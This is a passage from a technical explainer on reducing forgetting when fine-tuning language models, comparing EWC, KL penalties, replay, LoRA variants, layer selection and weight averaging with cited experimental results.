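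penalty = (λ/2) × the sum, over all weights i, of F_i × (w_i − w_i⁰)².

F_i is the weight's Fisher information. To calculate it, the developer takes old inputs x, samples answers y from the original model, and averages the square of the derivative of ln π(y|x) with respect to w_i. F_i is large if a small change in the weight would greatly change the probabilities of the model's answers.

Suppose two weights have Fisher information F of 100 and 1, and λ is 1. Moving the first by 0.1 adds ½ × 100 × 0.01, or 0.5, to the penalty, while moving the second by the same amount adds only 0.005. Now suppose both weights start at 0 and the new task's loss for each is ½(w − 1)², which is lowest at 1. Training minimises the sum of the loss and the penalty, so each weight settles at 1/(1 + F), which is about 0.01 for the first and 0.5 for the second. L2-SP with α at 1 would move both to 0.5, even though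 the first matters far more to the old task.

### Why Fisher information approximates an output penalty

The factor F_i comes from the KL divergence between the original model and the changed one. Let d be a small change in the weights. For one prompt, the log-probability of an answer y changes approximately as follows:

ln π_new(y) ≈ ln π_old(y) + g(y)·d + ½ d·H(y)d,

where g is the gradient of the log-probability and H is its matrix of second derivatives. KL(old‖new) is the average of ln π_old(y) − ln π_new(y) over answers drawn from the original model, so

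KL ≈ −(average of g)·d − ½ d·(average of H)d.

The probabilities of all answers add up to 1 whatever the weights are. Differentiating this sum once shows that the average of g is zero, so the first term vanishes. Differentiating it again shows that the average of H is −F, where F is the Fisher matrix, the average product of the gradient with itself. This leaves

KL ≈ ½ d·Fd.

EWC keeps only the diagonal entries of F, which gives half the sum of F_i × d_i². With λ at 1, its penalty therefore estimates how far the model's outputs have moved on the old data. Computing the penalty requires no old data once the Fisher information has been calculated. KL(new‖old) has the same approximation, so the direction of the divergence matters only for larger changes.

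The approximation can fail badly for large changes. For example, a model might choose between two answers using a single weight equal to the difference between their scores. At a weight of 6, the model gives the right answer 99.75 per cent of the time, and the Fisher information is 0.9975 × 0.0025, or about 0.0025. Moving the weight to 0 reduces the model to guessing. The true divergence is 0.68 nats, but the approximation gives only 0.04. The Fisher information is close to zero when the model is confident, so EWC can badly underestimate the divergence caused by losing a confident answer.

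Dropping the off-diagonal entries causes a different error. If the output depends on the sum of two weights, raising both by 0.1 has twice the effect of raising only one, and the penalty should be 0.02 × F. The diagonal version gives 0.01 × F. It also gives 0.01 × F when one weight rises by 0.1 and the other falls by 0.1, even though the output doesn't change.

Li and colleagues also tried a Fisher-weighted version of L2-SP, but recommended the plain version as a baseline because they judged methods by accuracy on the new task. Memory use is another obstacle for large models. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning* that EWC requires a frozen copy of the old weights and a Fisher value for every weight, which brings the memory overhead to three times the size of the original model.

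### Matching the original model's outputs

A developer can also penalise changes in the outputs directly. Li and Hoiem did this for image classifiers in *Learning without Forgetting* (2016). Before training, they ran the original network on the new task's images and recorded its outputs for the old tasks. They then added separate outputs for the new task and trained the network on two losses together, one for labelling the new images correctly and one for reproducing the recorded outputs. This is distillation with the original model as the teacher. A larger weight on the second loss favours the old tasks over the new one.

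The method needs no old images, but it measures the old outputs only on new images. *An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* (2022) notes that these may be a poor sample of the old tasks' images, so the method helps most when the old and new images look alike. If a general classifier is trained to distinguish dog breeds, the penalty keeps its old outputs stable for pictures of dogs but may do little for pictures of lorries.

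Language models pose a further difficulty because all tasks share the same outputs. On a prompt from the new task, staying close to the original model's answer conflicts with learning a different one. The KL penalty in RLHF creates the same conflict because it applies to the same prompts as the reward. The developer could instead measure the divergence on unrelated prompts, which would protect more of the old skills and interfere less with the new one. A much stronger KL penalty on InstructGPT's training prompts reduced the reward without fully restoring reading comprehension.

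Some methods measure changes in a model's internal activations, which lie between its weights and its final outputs. The retain term in RMU, the unlearning method, penalises these changes. In *Stability-Plasticity Balance via Singular-Vector Selection in LLM Continual Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimate how far a weight update would move each layer's output on general text, but they use the estimate to choose what to train, not as a term in the loss.

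### What a small KL divergence guarantees

A measured KL divergence limits how much a model's behaviour can have changed, which a distance between weights does not. By Pinsker's inequality, if two models differ by K nats on a prompt, the probability of any set of answers differs between them by at most √(K/2). The same holds for averages over prompts, so an average divergence of 0.02 nats limits the average shift in probability to 0.1. If the original model answered 80 per cent of those prompts correctly, the trained model answers at least 70 per cent correctly. The bound holds for either direction of KL and for any training method.

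The guarantee covers only the prompts on which the developer measured the divergence and, if the sample was large enough, new prompts drawn in the same way. Even on the measured prompts, the average divergence can be small when the model's answers to some prompts have changed a lot. If one prompt in 1,000 has a divergence of 20 nats and the rest have none, the average is 0.02 nats, but the model's answers to that one prompt could be completely different from the original model's.

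The divergence figure must also cover whole answers. A divergence of 0.02 nats per token adds up to 4 nats over 200 tokens, and Pinsker's inequality gives no useful limit above 2 nats, where its limit on the shift in probability reaches 1. Adding a KL penalty to the loss does not by itself guarantee any particular bound, because λ sets only how heavily the loss penalises divergence. The developer has to measure the divergence after training.

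### Replaying old data

Replay measures change by its effect on the old loss. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, write the loss for a mixture in which a share p of the data comes from pretraining as

loss = (1 − p) × fine-tuning loss + p × pretraining loss.

Replay has the form of a penalty, but it does not refer to the original model. It discourages only changes that make the old text less probable, and it rewards changes that make that text more probable, whereas a KL penalty discourages any departure from the original model's probabilities, including corrections of its mistakes.

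Bethune and colleagues pretrained models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, then fine-tuned them on 300,000 to 30 million tokens from 12 kinds of text, with p between 0 and 5 per cent. Over about 1,500 runs, the following formula predicted the pretraining loss closely:

rise in pretraining loss = A × D^b / ((1 + B × p) × N)^a + E,

where D is the number of distinct fine-tuning tokens, N is the number of parameters, and the other letters are constants fitted to each kind of text. Larger models forget less, and larger fine-tuning datasets cause more forgetting. Replay has the same effect in the formula as multiplying the size of the model by 1 + B × p.

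Their rule of thumb is that 1 per cent of pretraining data is enough to prevent forgetting, but the fitted constants suggest that this depends on the material. For the smallest model and 30 million tokens of mathematics, they imply a rise of 1.82 nats without replay and 0.12 nats with 1 per cent replay. For legal texts, the rise is 0.40 nats without replay and 0.18 nats with it, so nearly half remains. Replay helped most with text very unlike the pretraining data, and such text also caused the most forgetting.

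In Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan's mixture model, which has no prompts, training data that is 1 per cent old would preserve the old behaviour in only 1 per cent of answers. Replay works better in language models because the preceding words usually indicate whether the text is an email or a proof, so the model can fit both.

Replay at 1 per cent barely harmed performance on the new task, although training took more steps to reach its best result. When fine-tuning data was scarce, some replay even improved performance on new text by reducing overfitting. With too much replay, the model saw too little of the new material and learned it less well. Bethune and colleagues measured only loss, however, and a model could lose a particular skill while its average loss rose only slightly.

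They also replayed the actual pretraining data. Developers who fine-tune somebody else's model can rarely do this because, as Wang and colleagues point out, the data is usually unavailable. They can use public text instead, but it may not exercise the same skills.

The choice of old data also matters when the developer wants to remove a capability. L2-SP protects whatever the original weights could do, including things the developer doesn't want. With replay, the developer can leave out text about nerve agents, for example, so that nothing in the loss favours keeping that knowledge. This may not be enough, since Marosi and Antal's chess models regained an unlearned skill within 12 steps of training on games that left it out.

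### How much learning the penalties cost

Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplicative Modulation for Adaptation*, tested EWC at several strengths. They trained GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) on eight kinds of text in turn, using rank-8 LoRA. After each kind, they estimated the Fisher information of the LoRA weights from 64 training sequences. The table shows changes in perplexity relative to the pretrained model. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a negative change is an improvement.

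| Training | Each kind of text, just after training on it | Seven earlier kinds, at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | −24.3% | +11.7% |
| No penalty, lower learning rate | −21.5% | +14.0% |
| EWC, λ = 1,000 | −24.1% | +3.3% |
| EWC, λ = 10,000 | −21.5% | −5.3% |
| EWC, λ = 100,000 | −14.7% | −11.7% |
| Replay | −22.4% | −13.7% |

Without a penalty, the model ended up worse on the earlier texts than before it had trained on them. The weakest penalty prevented most of this damage and barely reduced the improvement on new text. Stronger penalties gave more protection but reduced that improvement further, and the strongest removed about two fifths of the original improvement.

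EWC did more than slow training down. With a λ of 10,000, the model learned exactly as much as it did without a penalty at the lower learning rate, but its perplexity on earlier texts was 5.3 per cent below the original model's instead of 14 per cent above it. This comparison used only one alternative learning rate.

Replay beat the two stronger EWC settings on both measures. It required only 16 stored sequences for each earlier kind of text, which the model saw in every fourth training step. Yao and colleagues emphasise that their method, which only rescales existing weights, does as well as replay on the earlier texts, but it learned less, improving by 17.3 per cent on new text. None of the figures measures general ability, because the Fisher information and the replayed sequences came from the eight training texts, not from pretraining.

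Zheng and colleagues reduced the computing resources EWC needs by combining it with LoRA in a different way. LoRA builds its change to the weights by multiplying two small matrices. Doubling one matrix and halving the other leaves the model the same, but penalising the matrices separately would still treat this as a change. They therefore penalise the product. On a sequence of ten image-classification tasks, final accuracy was 83.0 per cent without a penalty, 86.4 with separate penalties and 87.9 with a penalty on the product.

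They also measured stability and plasticity. Stability is 100 per cent minus the average relative fall in accuracy from each task's best. Plasticity is accuracy on a task just after learning it, as a percentage of the accuracy of a model trained on that task alone.

| Image dataset | LoRA: stability | LoRA: plasticity | With EWC: stability | With EWC: plasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 87.6 | 98.9 | 94.5 | 98.0 |
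| DomainNet | 81.3 | 97.9 | 91.5 | 93.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 78.6 | 99.6 | 95.6 | 93.2 |
| ImageNet-A | 85.6 | 97.6 | 89.5 | 92.8 |

EWC improved stability and reduced plasticity on all four datasets, but the trade-off was much better on CIFAR-100 than on ImageNet-A. There is less evidence for language models. On sequences of text-classification tasks, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct reached an average accuracy of 63.1 per cent with EWC, compared with 60.0 and 60.3 for two other methods designed to reduce forgetting. Zheng and colleagues did not report results for plain LoRA on these tasks, so it is unclear how much EWC itself contributed.

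The best value of λ also depends on how the developer estimates the Fisher information. Zheng and colleagues mostly used the correct labels, which takes less computation than drawing answers from the model, and λ worked best at 10 million. When they used the exact definition with 500 examples, the best value was 100,000. The best λ in one paper therefore doesn't show which value to use in another.

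*Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Loke, Quadri and colleagues, 2025), a replication that shares its title with the original EWC paper, reports the same pattern in an older kind of test. In small networks trained on altered images of handwritten digits, EWC greatly reduced forgetting but slightly impaired learning.

How well a penalty works also depends on how the model was pretrained. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026) compared models pretrained with AdamW and with Muon, a newer optimiser. After a short pretraining run, the Muon models usually had the better trade-off between learning and forgetting, and after a long one the AdamW models did. The researchers then repeated the comparison on 60-million-parameter models with 10 to 30 per cent replay, or with EWC at four strengths, sweeping the learning rate each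 time.

Replay and EWC both reduced forgetting, though the paper shows the amounts only in graphs. On two of the four fine-tuning datasets, they could delay the point at which AdamW overtook Muon from 80 to 320 pretraining tokens per parameter. With long enough pretraining, AdamW was still ahead in all but one case, so neither remedy made up for a starting model that forgets easily.

### Reinforcement learning without the KL penalty

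Some recipes for training on verifiable rewards leave out the KL penalty. This saves computing, because the penalty requires the reference model to calculate probabilities for every sampled answer. The penalty is also less necessary when a program checks the answers. With a learned reward model, it slows the drift towards answers that the reward model scores wrongly, whereas a comparison with a known solution remains valid however unusual the answer is. (An incomplete test suite is still open to exploitation.)

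The KL penalty can also prevent a model from learning to solve hard problems, because it heavily penalises answers that the original model almost never produced, such as an unfamiliar long chain of reasoning. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the ideal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of being correct by exp(1/β). If β is 0.2, the odds rise by a factor of 148. The ideal policy then solves a problem 99 per cent of the time if the reference solves it half the time, but only 1.5 per cent of the time if the reference solves it once in 10,000 attempts. Halving β to 0.1 raises the latter figure to 69 per cent.

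*RL's Razor* and *Retaining by Doing* found that leaving out the penalty made little difference to forgetting, except in Llama models trained on IFEval, so the penalty is not always redundant.

Olmo 3's reinforcement learning stage also had no KL penalty, and it undid most or all of the earlier gains on PopQA's questions about obscure facts. A penalty might have prevented this if the training prompts had included such questions. A penalty applied only to mathematics and programming prompts would have had little direct effect on the model's answers about obscure facts.

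## Restricting which weights can change

A penalty discourages changes to the weights, but a large enough gain on the new task can outweigh it. A developer can instead rule out some changes by freezing weights, so that training never updates them. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes all the original weights and trains a small added matrix, while layer selection trains only some of the model's layers. These methods keep the same loss or reward but limit which settings of the weights training can reach.

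In the earlier example with two weights, EWC held the weight that matters for old tasks at about 0.01 and let the other move to 0.5, halfway to the new task's ideal value of 1. If the developer freezes the important weight instead, it stays at 0 and the other reaches 1. Freezing acts like an infinitely strong penalty on some weights and no penalty on the rest, so it protects old skills only if the developer freezes the right weights.

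### Low-rank updates

For a weight matrix W₀ with m rows and n columns, LoRA uses

W = W₀ + s × B × A,

where B has m rows and r columns, A has r rows and n columns, and s is a fixed scale. The number r is the rank. The product of B and A is zero at the start, so training begins from the original model. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix contains 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, A and B together contain 16 × (4,096 + 4,096), or 131,072, which is 0.8 per cent as many.

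The rank limits the directions of the change but not its size. The matrix A condenses the 4,096 numbers in the layer's input to 16, and B turns those 16 into an addition to the layer's output. If A condenses an input to 16 zeros, the layer's output for that input is unchanged. Most real inputs will not produce all zeros, and the formula does not limit how large training can make the addition.

### Removing the adapter

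LoRA offers one strict guarantee. If the developer stores the adapter (A and B) separately from W₀, deleting it restores the original model exactly. The guarantee no longer holds if the developer merges the adapter into W₀ and keeps only the sum.

Deleting the adapter also fails to restore the original model for some variants of LoRA. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (Li, Lu and Liu, 2026) compares six kinds of adapter. Two of them, PiSSA and MiLoRA, begin by moving part of the original matrix into the adapter, so the frozen matrix is W₀ minus the adapter's starting value. To recover W₀ after deleting the trained adapter, the developer also needs a copy of that starting value.

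The restored model has all its old skills but not the new one, so the guarantee doesn't help a user who needs both at once. The guarantee is also a weakness when the developer wants to remove a capability. If the developer suppresses the capability by training a separate adapter, anyone who has the files can restore it by deleting the adapter, without retraining.

### Why frozen weights can give different answers

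A model's output depends on all its weights together, so training a few of them can change any answer. If a developer froze everything except one number, which the model adds to the score of the token that ends an answer, training could raise that number until the model ended every answer before writing a word. The model would then get zero on every test that needs a written answer, even though billions of its weights had not changed.

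The effect is usually less extreme, but the same mechanism applies generally. Training a layer changes its activations, so the frozen layers after it apply the same weights to different inputs. The share of frozen weights is therefore a poor measure of how much of its capabilities a model has kept.

### Does LoRA forget less than full fine-tuning?

Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) found that LoRA learns less than full fine-tuning but also forgets less (*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*). Learning less does not seem to fully explain why it forgets less. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) compared models that fitted the new task equally well, and LoRA still forgot less, both in Llama-2-7B and in the much smaller RoBERTa. They warn, however, that this is "not a guarantee".

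Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, reached a different conclusion. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on mathematics problems, largely following the settings of Biderman and colleagues. They tried four learning rates for full fine-tuning and four for LoRA at ranks of 16, 64 and 256, and tested checkpoints saved during training. For any LoRA checkpoint, they could find a full fine-tuning checkpoint that had learned more and forgotten less. The same was true of a 123-million-parameter GPT-2 model they had pretrained themselves. In that model, higher LoRA ranks generally gave a better trade-off between learning and forgetting than lower ones, the opposite of what one would expect if low rank protected old skills.

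The two papers disagree because they use different rules to decide which runs to compare. The scores below are invented to show how.

| Run | Mathematics | General tests |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, high learning rate | 66 | 55 |
| Full fine-tuning, low learning rate | 63 | 61 |
| LoRA, best learning rate for mathematics | 62 | 60 |

Biderman and colleagues gave each method the learning rate that was best for the new task. Under that rule, LoRA is compared with the full fine-tuning run that scored 66, and it appears to learn 4 points less and retain 5 points more. If every learning rate is included, the full fine-tuning run with the lower learning rate learns more and retains more than LoRA. Liu and colleagues applied the same rule to their own Llama runs and also found that LoRA learned less and forgot less than full fine-tuning.

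The single-rate rule also affected the comparison of ranks. Models trained at rank 64 appeared to forget more than those trained at rank 256, mainly because training at rank 256 failed at the highest learning rate. The best remaining rate for rank 256 was lower, and lower rates cause less forgetting.

A comparison of LoRA and full fine-tuning at equal training loss can still unfairly favour LoRA if the full fine-tuning run used a needlessly high learning rate. Rofin and colleagues found that, among models with the same training loss, those trained at higher learning rates had forgotten more.

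LoRA is probably the safer choice for a developer who tunes only for the new task. A developer who can try several learning rates and test old skills each time may do better with full fine-tuning, but the evidence for this is narrow because Liu and colleagues list LoRA settings only for mathematics. In Xue and Mirzasoleiman's refusal training, LoRA had a better trade-off than full fine-tuning.

### LoRA and its variants

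Li and colleagues compared LoRA with five competing methods but not with full fine-tuning, so their results do not settle the dispute. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 20,000 examples of mathematics or programming, and an image generator on pictures of one cat. They chose each method's learning rate by performance on the new task and repeated each run three times.

Any matrix is a sum of rank-1 pieces, called singular components, each with its own strength. PiSSA starts its adapter from the strongest components of the original weight matrix, and MiLoRA starts from the weakest. OFT multiplies the original matrix by a rotation, and HRA multiplies it by a series of reflections. Both change the directions of the components but not their strengths. DoRA is LoRA with a separately trained length for each row of the matrix.

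The table shows Llama's results after training on programming. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ are programming tests, and the last column is the rise in the model's loss on encyclopaedia text.

| Method | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | Rise in loss on general text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.7 | 50.8 | 0 |
| LoRA | 37.0 | 54.8 | 0.011 |
| DoRA | 37.8 | 56.1 | 0.014 |
| HRA | 35.6 | 55.6 | 0.015 |
| MiLoRA | 37.8 | 54.1 | 0.023 |
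| OFT | 39.0 | 54.4 | 0.025 |
| PiSSA | 40.5 | 53.9 | 0.043 |

LoRA forgot least in 9 of the 12 settings (four of six in mathematics, both in programming and three of four for images). Some of these differences are too small to mean much. At the smallest adapter size for images, the measure of unwanted change was 14.2 for LoRA and 14.8 for HRA, but HRA's three runs had a standard deviation of 4.1.

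Learning rate affected the ranking here as well. With the smallest adapters on Qwen, LoRA reached its best mathematics score at a high learning rate, and it forgot more than any other method. PiSSA's poor retention is harder to explain by learning rate, because PiSSA also forgot the most in every complete comparison of the language models at equal learning rates and adapter sizes.

Preserving the strengths of the components did not reliably protect old skills. OFT and HRA, which preserve them, had no consistent advantage, and ordinary LoRA barely changed the strengths anyway. With the largest adapters on Llama, PiSSA changed the angles between the rows of the weight matrices less than LoRA did, but caused more forgetting in all three runs.

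Few papers on these methods tune them so carefully. Li and colleagues reviewed 64 papers that proposed a method and compared it with another. Only seven clearly tried at least three learning rates for each method and chose between them on separate validation data. Only nine clearly trained both methods more than once and reported the variation. Many claims that a new adapter beats LoRA may therefore reflect a badly chosen learning rate for LoRA.

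### Using the optimiser from pretraining

The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, also affects forgetting without altering the objective. Liu and colleagues pretrained one GPT-2 model with AdamW and another with Muon, then fine-tuned both with each optimiser on mathematics, general instructions and programming. In all six cases, keeping the pretraining optimiser gave the better trade-off between learning and forgetting. Models fine-tuned with a version of plain gradient descent learned the new tasks reasonably well but forgot significantly more for the same amount of learning.

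Their explanation starts from the second-order approximation that also underlies EWC. If pretraining has ended near a minimum of its loss, a small change D to one layer's weights raises that loss roughly in proportion to

½ × the average of |D × x|²,

where x is the layer's input on pretraining text. The damage therefore depends on how the change combines with the inputs the layer usually receives.

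AdamW tends to change all the weights in a layer by similar amounts. Suppose 4,096 weights feed into one output and each rises by 0.001. The output then changes by 0.001 for an input of length 1 concentrated in a single entry, but by up to 0.064 for an input of the same length spread evenly over all 4,096 entries, where each entry is 1/64. Liu and colleagues found that inputs were more concentrated in models pretrained with AdamW than in those pretrained with Muon, so AdamW's updates should do less harm to the AdamW-pretrained models. Muon limits how much the output can change for any input of a given length, which suits the models it pretrained because their inputs are more spread out.

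The proof that matching the optimisers is within a constant factor of the best choice assumes an idealised version of this difference in the inputs. Most of the experiments used small models, and the 7-billion-parameter test covered only a model pretrained with AdamW.

An optimiser that is good for pretraining is not necessarily good for fine-tuning. The GPT-2 model pretrained with Muon started with a lower loss on all three new tasks. When each model was fine-tuned with the optimiser used to pretrain it, the Muon model had a much better trade-off on general instructions and a slightly better one on programming, but a slightly worse one on mathematics. Liu and colleagues suspect that Muon makes models memorise examples before they learn the patterns in them. To test this, they trained models on a mixture of normal text and text with shuffled tokens, which a model can only memorise. Given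 128 tokens of shuffled text from the training set, the Muon model predicted the next token correctly 65 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for the AdamW model. In normal text, the figures were 89 per cent for Muon and 90 per cent for AdamW.

### Freezing most of BERT

In *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning*, Pandey (2026) trained BERT, an older and much smaller language model, on four text-classification tasks in turn. Forgetting is the average fall in accuracy on the first three tasks by the end of training. The EWC figures come from separate runs and are for EWC's best setting.

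| Method | Forgetting | Final accuracy on all four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 19.9 | 64.5 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 0.6 | 59.5 |
| EWC | 15.5 | 67.0 |

LoRA forgot almost nothing but still had the lowest final accuracy. Adding the forgetting back to the final scores shows that the fully trained models averaged about 79 per cent just after learning each task, and the LoRA models about 60 per cent. Each task has only two possible answers, so random guessing would score 50 per cent, and the LoRA models had learned little that they could forget.

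The learning rate may be the cause, because Pandey used the same one, 0.00002, for both methods. Liu and colleagues tried rates on Llama that were five times as high for LoRA as for full fine-tuning. With a higher rate, LoRA might have learned more of each task and also forgotten more.

Pandey also varied how much of BERT was frozen. Training only the top two of its 12 layers, which froze 86.5 per cent of the weights, led to 14.8 per cent forgetting, and training only the top layer led to 13.2 per cent. Also freezing that layer's attention weights raised the frozen share to 95.1 per cent and reduced forgetting to 5.2 per cent. With all 12 layers frozen and only the final classifier trained, forgetting was 3.1 per cent, close to the 2.6 per cent for LoRA in the same set of runs.

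Pandey concludes that LoRA prevents forgetting mainly because it freezes the original weights, not because its updates have low rank. This is plausible, since training the classifier alone prevented forgetting nearly as well. But Pandey gives no accuracies alongside the forgetting figures, so the versions that forgot less may have learned less.

Freezing also failed to protect every task. When Pandey added two more tasks to the sequence, LoRA, which trained fewer than 1 per cent of the weights, still had average forgetting of only 5.6 per cent, but accuracy at recognising paraphrases fell by more than 35 points. A model could lose that much on a two-way test by switching from always giving one label to always giving the other. If the first label were right 68 per cent of the time, accuracy would fall by 36 points.

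### Choosing which layers to train

Standard LoRA puts an adapter in every layer. In *Where to Adapt Matters*, Pang, Sun and colleagues (2026) place adapters only in layers that substantially change the direction of the activations. To find these layers, they run the original model on prompts from the new task and measure the cosine similarity between each layer's input and output at the last token. A layer gets an adapter if its similarity is below a chosen threshold. This selection takes a single forward pass and doesn't require answers to the prompts.

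These layers also tend to have high Fisher information for the new task. Across four models and two tasks, the rank correlation between similarity and Fisher information ranged from −0.76 to −0.91. EWC uses Fisher information from old tasks to decide which weights to protect, whereas this method in effect uses Fisher information from the new task to decide which layers to train.

The table shows average scores for Llama-3.2-3B, after training on mathematics, on three mathematics tests and three commonsense and science tests. L2-SP and EWC here are penalties added to standard LoRA.

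| Method | Mathematics | Commonsense |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.0 | 59.1 |
| LoRA in all layers | 65.8 | 43.8 |
| LoRA with L2-SP | 65.2 | 52.5 |
| LoRA with EWC | 65.2 | 50.9 |
| LoRA in selected layers | 66.9 | 58.1 |

Selecting layers kept almost all of the average commonsense score without reducing what the model learned. But the score on Social IQA, which asks about everyday social situations, fell from 58.8 to 52.6, while the score on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, rose by 6 points.

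Three multiple-choice tests are a narrow measure of retention, as Pang and colleagues acknowledge, and the scores seem to depend heavily on how a model answers. Before training, Llama-3-8B averaged 32.0 on these tests, far below the smaller Llama-3.2-3B. After standard LoRA training, it scored 18.5 per cent on Social IQA, where random guessing among the three options would score about 33. A model that still gave valid answers would be unlikely to score so low, so some of the measured forgetting may be a change in answer format. Selecting layers may have preserved the model's tendency to pick an option as much as any commonsense knowledge.

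It is also unclear why retention is better. Fisher information for mathematics can explain why the selected layers are enough for learning mathematics, but it does not measure which layers matter for commonsense.

By contrast, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, recommend training only the middle layers. They compared original and fine-tuned versions of models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and found that the final layers changed most. They argue that new information overwrites old features there. On the mathematics test GSM8K, OLMo2-7B scored 37.5 per cent when only its middle layers were trained, compared with 28 per cent for standard LoRA. Training only the bottom or top fifth of the layers made performance worse.

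In the Llama models that Pang and colleagues examined, Fisher information was generally highest in the early layers and rose again in the last ones, so their rule would tend to select many of the layers that Zhao and colleagues leave out. Both rules could work in the settings where they were tested, because the GSM8K result concerns learning, not retention, and the two studies used mostly different models. For now, developers can't rely on either rule without testing it on the model they are training.

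### Averaging the weights before and after training

A developer can also limit the change after training has finished. If θ₀ stands for all the weights before a training stage and θ₁ for all the weights after it, the averaged model is

θ = (1 − α) × θ₀ + α × θ₁.

Averaging the old and new weights, with a share α for the new ones, gives the old model when α is 0 and the new model when α is 1. For a LoRA model, this is the same as multiplying the adapter's scale, s, by α.

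To see why this can help, suppose that, along the straight line between the two models, the loss on old tasks is a parabola with its minimum at θ₀, and the loss on the new task is a parabola with its minimum at θ₁. A model a fraction α of the way from θ₀ to θ₁ has 1 − (1 − α)² of the improvement on the new task and α² of the damage to old tasks. Halfway, it has 75 per cent of the improvement and 25 per cent of the damage. Real losses need not have this shape, and an averaged model could in principle be worse than both originals.

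In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023), Lin, Lin and colleagues borrowed the method from research on making classifiers work on unfamiliar data. They instruction-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B, then repeatedly had it write several answers to each prompt and fine-tuned it on the one a reward model scored highest. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension steadily got worse, while performance on commonsense questions rose at first and then fell.

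They compared averaging with early stopping, LoRA, penalties on changes to the weights and a penalty on changes to the outputs. All of these reduced forgetting but lowered the reward. Over a range of settings, averaging gave a better trade-off between forgetting and reward than nearly all the others. It also did better than replay on two of three kinds of test, even when they replayed up to four times as much pretraining text as there was alignment data. They suggest that replay was less effective because even this much text was only about 0.01 per cent of the pretraining data.

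Averaging only the first 8 of the 26 layers improved both the reward and the old skills. Lin and colleagues attribute this to early layers representing basic features, such as word meanings, that many tasks share. Their theory uses a simplified classifier in which each feature sometimes fails, and combining two different sets of useful features makes it less likely that they all fail together. Because the classifier is simplified, the theory supports their explanation only by analogy.

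Lin and colleagues then let α differ between the early, middle and late layers, choosing the three values that gave the highest reward for a fixed average. They applied this method to Zephyr-7B-β, a model trained with DPO, using an average α of 0.2. Its win rate against GPT-4 rose from 8.1 to 9.3 per cent, its reading comprehension score from 37.5 to 38.9 and its translation score from 36.6 to 37.2. Every measure improved, but only slightly, and they say that some of the alignment tax remains.

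Li and colleagues tried undoing training more selectively by restoring the original directions of either the strongest, the middle or the weakest singular components of each matrix in their trained models. Restoring the strongest components reduced forgetting the most for all six methods, on both language models and the image generator. The effect on the new skill was much less predictable. After mathematics training with LoRA, restoring the strongest components lowered Qwen's accuracy by 1 point and Llama's by 27. After training with PiSSA, it destroyed nearly all mathematical ability in both models, including what they had before training, presumably because the restored components no longer fitted with the trained ones.
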